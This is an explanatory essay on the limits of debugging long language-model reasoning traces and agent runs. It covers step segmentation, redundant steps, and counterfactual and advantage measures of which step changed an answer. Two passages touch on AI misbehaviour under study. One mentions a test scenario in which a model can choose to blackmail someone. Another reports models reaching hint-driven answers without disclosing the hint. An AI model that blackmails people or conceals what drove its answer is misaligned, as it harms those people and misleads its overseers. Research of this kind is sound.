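# Why step-by-step debugging of long language model reasoning traces is unreliable and costly

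## Reasoning traces and the step-by-step debugging loop

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its answer. It usually contains a restatement of the problem, calculations, objections to those calculations and second attempts, all in ordinary language. Because the trace is readable, an obvious way to fix a wrong answer is to find the step where the reasoning went wrong, correct it, and let the model continue from there. Programmers debug software in much the same way, by stopping a program at some line, inspecting its state and changing it. Whether this method works on traces depends on what a trace is and what counts as a step in it.

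### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the problem and its own earlier output, and a sampling routine draws one. The probability of a whole trace y₁…yₙ for a problem x is therefore the product P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁). Changing an early token changes the context for every later one, so a debugger cannot replace one part of a trace and expect the rest to stay the same. Because the sampling is random, the same model may also produce a different trace, with a different answer, when given the same problem again.

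*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) prints a small example nearly in full. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and leading zeros don't count. It therefore contributes only three digits, and the total is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, not the 5 × 4 = 20 that looks right at first.

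The model, a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek's R1, gets this wrong at first but ends with the correct answer. It computes 20 in sentence 8 (numbering from 0), writes "is that always the case?" in sentence 9, and settles on 20 in sentence 11. In sentence 13 it proposes using the decimal value, 419,430, instead. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and in sentence 41 the model arrives at 19. It then notes the conflict with its earlier 20, repeats the arithmetic, and only in sentence 66 suggests leading zeros as the explanation.

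This is a short trace. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, all on competition-style mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Length also depends on the effort setting that providers now offer. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running such models, raising this setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lengthens its average answer on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

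Outsiders cannot read all of this text. Anthropic tells developers that its interface returns a summary of the reasoning, never the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that customers cannot see reasoning tokens but are billed for them. Editing a raw trace therefore requires either a model with open weights or working at the company that runs the model.

### Agent runs

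An agent is a program that lets a model act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a code editor. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the program sends the model a prompt, calls the tool named in the model's response, and includes the tool's output in the next prompt. An agent's trace, also called an agent run, is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

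An agent's trace contains tool results as well as text the model wrote. Some of the agent's actions also change its environment, and rewinding the text doesn't undo those changes, so a deleted file stays deleted. To rerun the agent from the middle of the trace, a debugger has to restore the environment as well, an operation known as replay.

Agent runs are also long. Hutter and Pradel cite an earlier study in which the average run took between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. The office-style and coding sessions now used for testing are even longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that work with a simulated user, one of the longest runs had over 1,000 agent steps.

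### What counts as a step

The analyst has to choose what counts as a step, because nothing in the generation process marks where one ends. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, found no agreement in the literature on what the unit should be. Most commonly, analysts split the trace at every blank line. Bogdan and colleagues split it into sentences because they consider tokens too small to mean much and find that paragraphs tend to mix several moves. Others use transition words to find the boundaries. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model mark off its own thoughts as it writes.

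*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split the same 100 traces into paragraphs and then into sentences, which gave an average of 112 paragraphs or 182 sentences per trace. Sentences were more likely to contain only one kind of reasoning (89%, compared with 73% of paragraphs), but they cost 1.6 times as much to label.

Blank lines are only a rough guide to where one thought ends and the next begins. In a sample of 400 blank-line breaks, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found a change of thought at 28% to 33.5%, depending on the dataset. Changes of thought inside a step were rare (1% to 2.5%). Splitting a trace at blank lines therefore seldom puts two thoughts in one step, but about two-thirds of the splits fall in the middle of a thought.

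Models also differ in how freely they use line breaks. In *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for locating errors in mathematical solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the breaks so inconsistent that they had another model re-divide every solution into steps before people labelled it. The solutions then averaged five to nine steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) split traces at blank lines and counted dozens to more than 100 steps per trace for small Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, and hundreds to more than 1,000 with it on. The two papers' results about "steps" therefore concern very different units of text.

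Agent runs divide more naturally into steps, but the number of steps still depends on how a step is defined. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one thought, one action and the resulting observation. Its runs average 28 steps on software repair, 33 on terminal tasks and 10 on biological data analysis, with a maximum of 200. In other setups, a single message may call several tools. The runs in *Interlock* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, average 27.6 model turns but 42.1 tool calls.

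### The loop and its assumptions

In step-by-step debugging, someone splits the trace into steps, inspects them, picks a suspect, edits it, has the model regenerate everything after the edit, and checks the new answer. If the answer is still wrong, the loop starts again. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe the same sequence for agents in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*: capture the run, diagnose the failure, then correct the run and re-execute it.

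The prefix of a step is the problem plus all the steps before it. A rollout is one continuation that the model generates from a prefix to a final answer. The inspector may be a person or a judge, which is a language model instructed to read a trace and rate its steps or find the bad one.

Each stage depends on an assumption. Cutting the trace into units works only if a mistake fits inside one unit, and in the base-16 trace the mistake does not quite fit inside one sentence. Sentence 2, that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, is true. Sentence 8 has the form "if each digit is 4 bits, then 5 digits would be 20", which is sound as a conditional. The false claim appears without conditions only in sentence 11, several sentences after the reasoning went wrong. A paragraph would have contained the whole mistake, along with much that is correct.

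Inspection relies on the idea that the wording of a step reveals what the step does. Du and colleagues tested this idea and caution that readable text may not show which steps matter to the answer.

Picking one suspect step assumes that a single step caused the failure and that a reader can trace the failure back to it. Rahman and colleagues set aside a class of agent runs that fail without a single decisive mistake. Even when there is one, the symptom may appear late. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have been built on it.

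Whoever edits a step has to know what it should have been. This is easy for the base-16 problem. Zheng and colleagues' annotators all had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but when they were unsure how to solve an olympiad problem, they hesitated even to say which steps were wrong, and the team eventually gave them reference solutions. Even after a correct edit, the model may not build on a sentence it did not write.

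Regeneration keeps the prefix, so a debugger who relies on it assumes that the prefix is sound and that any change in the answer comes from the edit. The second assumption is unsafe because the model's continuations vary randomly. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternative continuations that the model produced from the position of sentence 13 without any correction; two led to the right answer and three to the wrong one. A debugger who edited sentence 8 and then got the answer 19 could not tell from one rollout whether the edit had any effect. With agents, the tools and their environment add more variation, and Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks give little support for controlling it.

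The last stage, checking the answer, requires a known answer or a reliable test. It also relies on a right answer as evidence that the trace has been repaired, which is unreliable on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions from 2024 open models that reached the correct final answer. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set.

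### Three targets under one name

"The faulty step" can mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from using a method designed to find one of them when the user wants another.

The **first incorrect step** is defined by the content of the trace. *ProcessBench* asks for the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because later steps become hard to grade. If a step wrongly finds x = 2, it is unclear whether a valid calculation with x = 2 should count as correct. Rahman and colleagues apply a related standard to agents, judging each decision by what the agent knew at the time. An error of this kind does not always make the run fail. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a model to score steps, points out that in a trace with backtracking, a later step can retract an earlier conclusion.

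The **step that most changed the outcome** is the one that, when added to the prefix, most changes the probability that a rollout reaches a given outcome, such as the correct answer. Du and colleagues call this change the step's advantage, and they call a step consequential when the change exceeds 0.1 in either direction. A consequential step can be an error or a good idea. A step on which the answer logically depends may still have an advantage of zero, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

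*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of a **decisive error**, which is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps and letting the later ones adjust, changes Z from 1 to 0. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Usage varies across the field, and *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of robot laboratory work, uses the term for the earliest uncorrected error after which a run can no longer succeed.

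In the base-16 trace, the first incorrect step, the step that most changed the outcome, and the decisive error do not coincide. The first incorrect step is sentence 8 or sentence 11, depending on how strictly one reads the "if", though a severe grader might choose sentence 3, where the model plans to multiply by four. Sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal, had the largest measured effect on the answer of any sentence in the trace, but it contains no error. The run has no decisive error because its final answer was correct.

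Now suppose the model had stopped at sentence 11 and answered 20. The run would have failed, correcting the count would have fixed the answer, and the first incorrect step would also have been the decisive error. People tend to picture this case when they think of debugging.

The first incorrect step can also differ from the decisive error in another way. Suppose the model goes on to the decimal conversion but miscopies 393,216 as 193,216 in sentence 23. The total becomes 219,430, which has 18 binary digits, and the model answers 18. The first incorrect step is still the early 20, but correcting it would not fix the miscopied number. If the model would have run the conversion anyway, the decisive error is sentence 23. Only rollouts could show which sentence changed the outcome most. A judge that excels at finding first errors would point to the early 20 in all three versions, but that is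 the right place to intervene in only one of them.

### Who debugs traces

Developers of agents do this work by hand, often from raw logs, though some tools now make it interactive. *AgentStepper* lets them pause a run, edit a prompt or tool call and continue, and *InconLens* (2026) lists other tools, including AGDebugger for teams of agents and ReTrace for the traces of reasoning models. In Hutter and Pradel's trial with twelve participants, AgentStepper raised the success rate at finding bugs in the agent's own program from 17% to 60%, but scores for understanding what the agent had done rose only from 64% to 67%. Evaluators inspect steps to check whether a right answer rests on sound reasoning, and they increasingly use models as judges. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) numbers the steps so that several models can cite where each defect occurs. Training methods inspect steps at the largest scale.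 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward for the final answer does not show which earlier step made an attempt fail. Some developers therefore train process reward models, which score steps individually. *InT* (2026) instead looks for errors inside failed traces, where more than 60% of first errors come after the 50th step. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) weights each step partly by whether later reasoning uses it, because a correct step may contribute nothing.

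## Redundant steps in long traces

A step is redundant if the model would have reached the same answer without it. Long traces contain many redundant steps, in which the model restates a result, derives it again, or keeps checking an answer it has already settled on. These steps take time to read and can make it harder to find the step that caused a failure.

Training partly explains this redundancy. Common reinforcement-learning methods reward a whole trace for its final answer, so text that comes after the answer earns the same credit as the reasoning that led to it. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. Its successful traces repeated their answers more often than its unsuccessful traces for the same problems. As training went on, checking phrases became more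 common both before and after the first correct answer in a trace.

### When the answer first appears

The simplest measure of redundancy uses trial answers. An analyst cuts the trace after each step, appends a phrase such as "So the answer is", and records what the model writes next. Every step after the first one whose trial answer matches the model's final answer counts as redundant. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-weight models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after they had reached their final answer.

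This does not mean that half of every trace is useless, because a trial answer shows what the model would write if interrupted, when it may still be exploring alternatives or correcting itself. Min and colleagues tested an existing rule that stops a trace as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the rule saved 91% of the tokens, but average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method waits until a step mostly repeats the one before it, then checks that the trial answer is confident and stable. It preserved accuracy but saved an average of 26.2% of tokens, well short of 41–52%.

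A second measure is the earliest step at which the *correct* answer appears. It requires an answer key, but it also works on traces that end in a wrong answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, find this step with trial answers. Wei and colleagues instead scan the text sentence by sentence with a program that extracts any answer stated so far and compares it with the key. The two methods can give different results because a trial answer may be right many steps before the model writes the answer down, and a text scan can pick up the right number from the middle of an unfinished calculation. Wei and colleagues do not assume that all text after this step is redundant.

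The base-16 trace shows why that caution is sensible. The model reaches 19 in sentence 41, so both measures would count everything after that as redundant, including sentence 66, which explains why the earlier 20 was wrong. Someone debugging the trace would most want to read that explanation, even though it had no effect on the answer.

### Harmless and harmful overthinking

Much of the text after a model reaches an answer is verification, which has rarely corrected anything in the open models studied so far. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* compared answers before and after these final checks. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The newer MiniMax-M2 checked its work more effectively.

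Caldarella and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after it reaches the right answer. Verbose overthinking still ends with the right answer, while harmful overthinking ends with a wrong one. They took traces from two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, and forced a trial answer after every step. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, they found harmful overthinking on 22.1% of questions for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the rate was 33.3% for both models.

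These are shares of all questions, and they are much larger as shares of the failures. Qwen3 got 44.2% of the GPQA questions wrong, so half of its failed traces contained a point at which the model would have answered correctly. On AIME 2025, the share was 80%. For InternS1, it was 57% on GPQA and 55% on AIME. If those right answers were genuine, a debugger who looks for the first mistake in such a trace may search the wrong part, because the model lost the answer later.

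Some of the right answers were probably lucky. GPQA questions offer four options, and Qwen3's traces on them averaged 125 steps, so a model that keeps changing its answer has many chances to pick the right option by luck. Caldarella and colleagues doubt this explanation because, in their tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking affected 24% of solved questions when the model had to write its own answer, compared with 11% when it chose from a list. But the two groups contained different questions, so the comparison doesn't rule out luck. The AIME figures also come from a small sample, because the competition has only 30 problems a year. It is safest to treat all these rates as upper estimates.

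Stopping traces early made the models lose right answers more often. On the image questions, the models averaged 17.2 steps and lost a right answer 10.1% of the time. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped each trace once its trial answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average length fell to 8.9 steps, but the rate of lost right answers rose to 18.4%. This is probably because some traces leave the right answer and later return to it, and the rule stops them before they return.

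They also compared the last prefix that still gave the right answer with the finished trace, and had a judge classify what went wrong in between. Across 4,842 harmful traces on the image questions, most failed because the model misread the image or made a logical error. Arithmetic mistakes were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

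### Necessary and sufficient steps

The measures so far divide a trace into a part before the answer and a part after it. A third measure scores each step separately. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt it from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. A trace is sufficient if it leads to the correct answer, and a step is necessary to the extent that the model fails when the step is replaced. Starting from a trace that reached the correct answer, they take the steps in order and do the following for each step t:

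1. Generate an alternative to step t that has a different meaning.
2. Generate k continuations from the alternative, and make sure that they do not repeat the original content.
3. Have a model score each continuation for correctness and coherence, which gives V₁ to Vₖ.
4. Compute the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS(t) ≈ 1 − (V₁ + … + Vₖ)/k. Keep the step if the result is above a chosen threshold, and drop it otherwise.

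If eight of ten continuations still succeed, for example, the step scores 0.2 and looks dispensable.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* applied this analysis to ten questions. The mean score was 0.41 before pruning and 0.88 after it, and the lowest score rose from 0.21 to 0.67. Part of this rise is automatic, because dropping the lowest-scoring steps raises the mean even if the other steps' scores don't change.

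A mean of 0.41 means that the model still succeeded about 59% of the time when someone replaced a typical step, not that 59% of the steps were redundant. As with advantage, even a step that the original argument depended on can score low if the model easily finds another way to the answer.

The amount of pruning varies widely. Yu and colleagues cut DeepSeek-R1's traces from an average of 29.7 steps to 6.1 on the MATH-500 benchmark, and from 157.8 to 68.3 on AIME problems. Traces from Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model that writes short solutions, barely shrank on AIME, from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Accuracy held steady or rose in all these cases, but the procedure uses the correct answer during pruning. Yu and colleagues list the choice of threshold, the cost and the quality of the replacement steps as unsolved problems. The most serious limitation for debugging is that the procedure skips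 any trace that ends in a wrong answer.

### How duplicate steps hide a cause

Suppose a shop sells pens for 3 dollars each and adds one free pen for every four that a customer buys. What do 20 pens cost? The customer pays for 16 and gets 4 free, so the answer is 48 dollars. A model writes:

- Step 1: Each pen costs 3 dollars.
- Step 2: One pen in four is free, and 20 ÷ 4 = 5, so the customer pays for 15.
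- Step 3: Let me check. The customer pays for three-quarters of the pens, and three-quarters of 20 is 15.
- Step 4: 15 × 3 = 45 dollars.

Steps 2 and 3 both make the mistake of treating one pen in four as free, when it should be one in five. A debugger now deletes steps and has the model redo the final calculation from what remains. We assume that the model uses any count of paid pens left in the trace, and counts correctly if there is none.

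| Deleted | Remaining source of "15 pens" | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steps 2 and 3 | 45 (wrong) |
| Step 2 | Step 3 | 45 (wrong) |
| Step 3 | Step 2 | 45 (wrong) |
| Steps 2 and 3 | None | 48 (right) |

If either step 2 or step 3 is enough to make the answer wrong, deleting one step at a time makes both look harmless. Let F(a, b) be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, where a and b are 1 when steps 2 and 3, respectively, are present and 0 when they are deleted. Removing only step 2 has an effect of F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of step 3. Removing both corrects the answer, an effect of F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

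Redundancy is less exact in real models, but the problem remains. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.95 when two redundant steps are both present, 0.90 when only one is, and 0.20 when neither is. Deleting one step lowers that probability by only 0.05, while deleting both lowers it by 0.75. If the debugger deletes one step and samples five new answers, all five will be wrong 59% of the time.

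Testing pairs of steps would find the cause in this example. But the traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed average 144 sentences, and a trace of that length has 10,296 pairs. The model may also have repeated its mistake more than once.

Regenerating the rest of the trace avoids part of the difficulty. If the debugger corrects step 2 and has the model regenerate everything after it, this also removes step 3, unless the model writes it again. Correcting step 3 instead is less useful, because the wrong count in step 2 stays in the prefix. So step 2 can be the decisive error even though deleting it alone changes nothing.

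Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found this masking in real traces. They used five open-weight models and mathematics problems that the models had solved correctly. In one experiment, they left the rest of the trace intact and altered a single sentence in one of four ways. They deleted it, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", paraphrased it, or replaced the model's internal activations for it with an average taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps even when the altered step is important.

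The experiment left the later steps in place, so the duplicates need not have been complete second derivations, since any later sentence that quotes a result also preserves it. All the traces were correct, so the experiment only shows duplicates masking useful steps. Repeated mistakes should mask each other in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

Removing steps in groups did affect whether the model could answer. Before their main analysis, Nikankin and colleagues deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it. By their counts, the model could no longer answer from the remaining text in 29% to 67% of the correct traces, depending on the model and dataset.

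Researchers looked for the smallest set of steps that would still support the answer. The shortest prefix from which the model could answer contained 34–64% of the steps on average. They then removed steps from this prefix as long as at least four out of five sampled answers stayed correct. They also required the shortened text to remain something the model might plausibly write, which prevented them from reducing a trace to a bare statement of the answer. The remaining core contained only 18–31% of the prefix. OLMo-3-7B-Think's traces averaged 191 steps on one dataset, and these percentages imply a core of about 17 steps.

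When Nikankin and colleagues removed steps in random order, the cores were almost as small, at 22–33% of the prefix. This suggests that a typical trace contains several overlapping sets of steps, any of which would be enough, so we can't assume that the original core is the set that produced the answer.

### Pruning before debugging

Pruning duplicate steps before looking for the cause of a mistake can still lead a debugger to blame the wrong step. The order of pruning determines which copy is blamed. In the pen example, a debugger who prunes step 3 will then find that deleting step 2 changes the answer, and will correctly blame step 2, but one who prunes step 2 will blame step 3, although the mistake began earlier. Deleting all the copies together avoids this problem if the debugger can recognise them.

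Where the trace is cut also matters. In a case of harmful overthinking, cutting at the first right answer discards the part where the model went wrong. It makes more sense to find the last prefix that still gives the right answer and inspect what comes after it, as Caldarella and colleagues did in their error analysis. If the trace never reached a right answer, cutting at the first appearance of the final wrong answer is safer, since whatever led the model to that answer must come earlier. Even then, the discarded text may include a passage in which the model noticed a contradiction.

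Wei and colleagues, who shorten successful traces for training, also don't assume it is safe to cut at the first appearance of the right answer, because it may be part of a provisional remark. They start at that sentence and add "Final Answer" to each successive prefix until the model gives the same answer and ends its reasoning. Then they have the model write out its solution again and keep the cut only if this solution also contains the right answer.

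Some repetition may be useful to the model. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* found that the share of steps that recall or reorganise earlier results was more than four percentage points higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones. In one failed trace, the model listed two conditions, worked on the first, and lost track of the second. The difference in shares is only a correlation, but pruning restatements as waste risks removing reminders that helped the model reason correctly.

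Reading the trace is a poor way to choose what to prune. Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the steps that influenced the answer and rank them by importance, then removed steps in that order. The remaining cores were larger than those left by random removal for all five models on both datasets. When Gemini had to label individual steps as removable or not, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small classifiers that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations were right at least 80% of the time, but using them requires access to the model's weights.

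## Measuring how much one step changes the outcome

A more direct test than deleting a step is to stop the trace just before and just after it, and compare the answers the model goes on to give. Researchers have developed several such measures, and they often pick out different steps in the same trace.

### Forced answering

The simplest measure, forced answering, relies on the same trial answers that analysts use to find redundant steps. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 of them after every sentence and scored each sentence by how much it changed their distribution, using a quantity called KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, it is

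D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose that before a certain sentence the model answers 19 half the time and 20 half the time, and that after it the model answers 19 in 90% of samples and 20 in 10%. With "before" as P and "after" as Q, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

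Forced answering underestimates the importance of steps whose effect comes later. In the base-16 trace, it misses the importance of sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal, because the model has not yet done the conversion. It assigns that importance to the calculations that follow. Across all 20 traces, sentences that carry out calculations scored highest on this measure.

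### Resampling and counterfactual importance

Resampling importance captures a step's later effects by letting the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence Sᵢ, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends just before Sᵢ and compared them with 100 rollouts from the prefix that includes it:

resampling importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)]

Here A′ is the final answer when the model writes its own sentence in place of Sᵢ, and A is the final answer when Sᵢ stays. The model now carries out any plan that Sᵢ proposes, so the measured effect of sentence 13 includes the conversion it leads to. In the base-16 trace, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and then rises sharply at sentence 13. The recovery is therefore easy to locate, but the damage builds up over seven sentences, and the one with the false conclusion, sentence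 11, is only part of it.

Resampling importance has a flaw of its own, which is that the replacement sentence may mean the same as the original. If 90 of 100 rollouts begin by repeating the same calculation, the two distributions will barely differ, and the measure can't show what would have happened without the calculation. Counterfactual importance keeps only the rollouts whose replacement sentence Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ:

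counterfactual importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Bogdan and colleagues compared meanings using a small language model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers. They treated two sentences as different if the similarity of their lists was below 0.8. This was the median for their pairs of original and replacement sentences, so filtering out rollouts with similar replacements discards about half of them. The filter discards more rollouts for calculations than for plans, because the preceding text largely determines calculations. They warn that the estimates become unstable when fewer than about ten rollouts remain.

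The filter probably also hides simple mistakes. In the earlier example of a model that miscopies 393,216 as 193,216, a replacement sentence with the right number differs from the original by one digit. The filter would almost certainly treat the two sentences as equivalent and discard the rollouts in which the model copied the number correctly.

Another problem is that the filter checks only the sentence at position i, and the model may write the missing content a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore define a stricter version, counterfactual++ importance, which keeps only rollouts where the content never returns:

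counterfactual++ importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

In a scenario where a model can choose to blackmail someone, ordinary counterfactual importance was about equal for all types of sentence, while the stricter version was higher for sentences that formed the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that their model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Even on ordinary counterfactual importance, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, scored higher on average than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. Calculations made up 33% of all sentences, compared with 16% for plans and 14% for expressions of doubt. Calculations probably scored lower because most of them follow from the method the model has already chosen. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar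 results on the same problems. These are averages over a small set of problems chosen for their uncertain outcomes, so a particular calculation could still have been decisive.

A sentence's effect on the final answer is also a poor guide to which later sentences used it. Bogdan and colleagues estimated which sentences depended on an earlier one from the same rollouts, by counting how often they still appeared when the earlier one was replaced. In one problem, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and reaches 89 instead of 90. In sentence 83 it decides to recheck the hundreds place. There is no mistake there, but the decision still made the sentence giving the final answer more likely by 0.41.

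Other methods trace such links without generating new text. They block the model's attention to an earlier passage and record how its predictions change. Bogdan and colleagues found that the results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (an average rank correlation of 0.20). *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that their version measures shifts in token probabilities at a position, not the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote there. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, blocks attention only at eight points where the model seems most uncertain. The top 5% of passages accounted for 23–28% of the measured influence, so influence was concentrated, but most of it still came from the other 95%. These methods need less computation than resampling, but they do not test whether the final answer would have been different.

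### Advantage

KL divergence has no sign. If the sentence in the first example had made 20 the answer in 90% of samples instead of 19, the score would still have been 0.51. Du and colleagues add that the score can rise when probability merely moves from one wrong answer to another. They prefer advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning that has a sign and tracks a single chosen outcome. As a formula, it is

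A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that a rollout from prefix s reaches the outcome, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after adding step a.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with two steps from one trace on a competition geometry problem. In step 220, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again. In step 305, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The steps look alike, but the first had no effect on the probability of reaching the trace's final answer, which was correct. The second raised it from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42, because it led the model to find a sign error in the point's position. The rollouts include this later discovery, so a step's advantage includes the effects of the later steps it leads to.

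The outcome can be either the correct answer or the answer the original trace gave, and the choice matters when debugging a failure. On a problem the model almost never solves, the probability of a correct answer is near zero throughout, so no step can lower it by much, but the probability of the trace's particular wrong answer may still change a lot. Du and colleagues measured each step's advantage towards the trace's own answer, which they call self-advantage, and found 7,563 consequential steps, about twice the 3,600 they found using correctness.

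The advantages of all the steps in a trace add up to the final value of V minus its starting value, because Q for each step equals V for the prefix that includes that step. With self-advantage, the final value is 1, so if the model starts with a 90% chance of reaching its eventual answer, the advantages add up to only 0.1. If it starts near zero, they add up to about 1, or an average of about 0.003 per step in a 300-step trace. Such a trace can contain a few large gains, but not many unless losses offset them.

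### How often a step matters

Du and colleagues measured advantage on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They generated ten traces per problem from each of three small Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off. They also ran the smallest model on three of the benchmarks with thinking mode on, excluding traces longer than 600 steps.

They generated 50 rollouts at every step, which is too few to detect a change of 0.1 in probability by comparing two neighbouring prefixes. They therefore used changepoint detection, which assumes that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. Pooling all the rollouts on either side of a jump gives a more precise estimate of its size. They counted a step as consequential only if the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could locate it at exactly that step.

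For the smallest model with thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential on one test set and 2.3% on another. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%, or one or two steps in a 300-step trace. These figures count only sharp jumps, so they may miss a slow drift. They also exclude about a quarter of the sufficiently large jumps, which Du and colleagues discarded because they couldn't attribute them to a single step.

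With thinking mode on, 59% of the model's wrong answers became likely gradually, and in only 24% did a single step account for at least half of the rise in probability. With thinking mode off, these sudden rises were more common than gradual ones (48–56% compared with 39–46%). So when a reasoning model fails, often no single step is mainly responsible for the wrong answer.

Even a sharp jump may not lead to a repairable mistake. In wrong traces, the step that stated the final answer was consequential more often than any other kind. Du and colleagues suggest that models with thinking mode off often invent a wrong answer at the end. A debugger who found such a step would know where the answer appeared, but not which part of the reasoning to correct.

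Many correct answers were likely before the model had written anything. Du and colleagues called a prefix "high" if at least 32 of its 50 rollouts were correct, enough to be confident that success was more likely than not. The share of traces that were high at every step rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models. "High" is a loose standard, since a 64% chance of success is far from certain, and leaving out the longest traces probably removed some hard problems. Still, the gains from thinking mode and size came mostly from problems the model was likely to solve from the start, and much less from discoveries it made while reasoning.

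The text of the problem can also determine the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of traces had a consequential step. A debugger searching those traces for the cause of the verdict would be searching the wrong text, because the cause was in the prompt.

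Macar and colleagues studied how such a hint affects the reasoning itself. They collected traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong multiple-choice answer without the model mentioning it. They copied the first i sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 rollouts. As i grew, the hinted answer usually became gradually more likely, with no sudden rise at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices, so correcting one would leave the others biased.

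### Early steps and settled answers

Liao, Chen and colleagues studied the first step in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of 60 competition problems and kept the 38 problems it solved only some of the time. They then had the model answer from the first step alone. When this early answer was right, the full trace ended correctly 79.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% when it was wrong.

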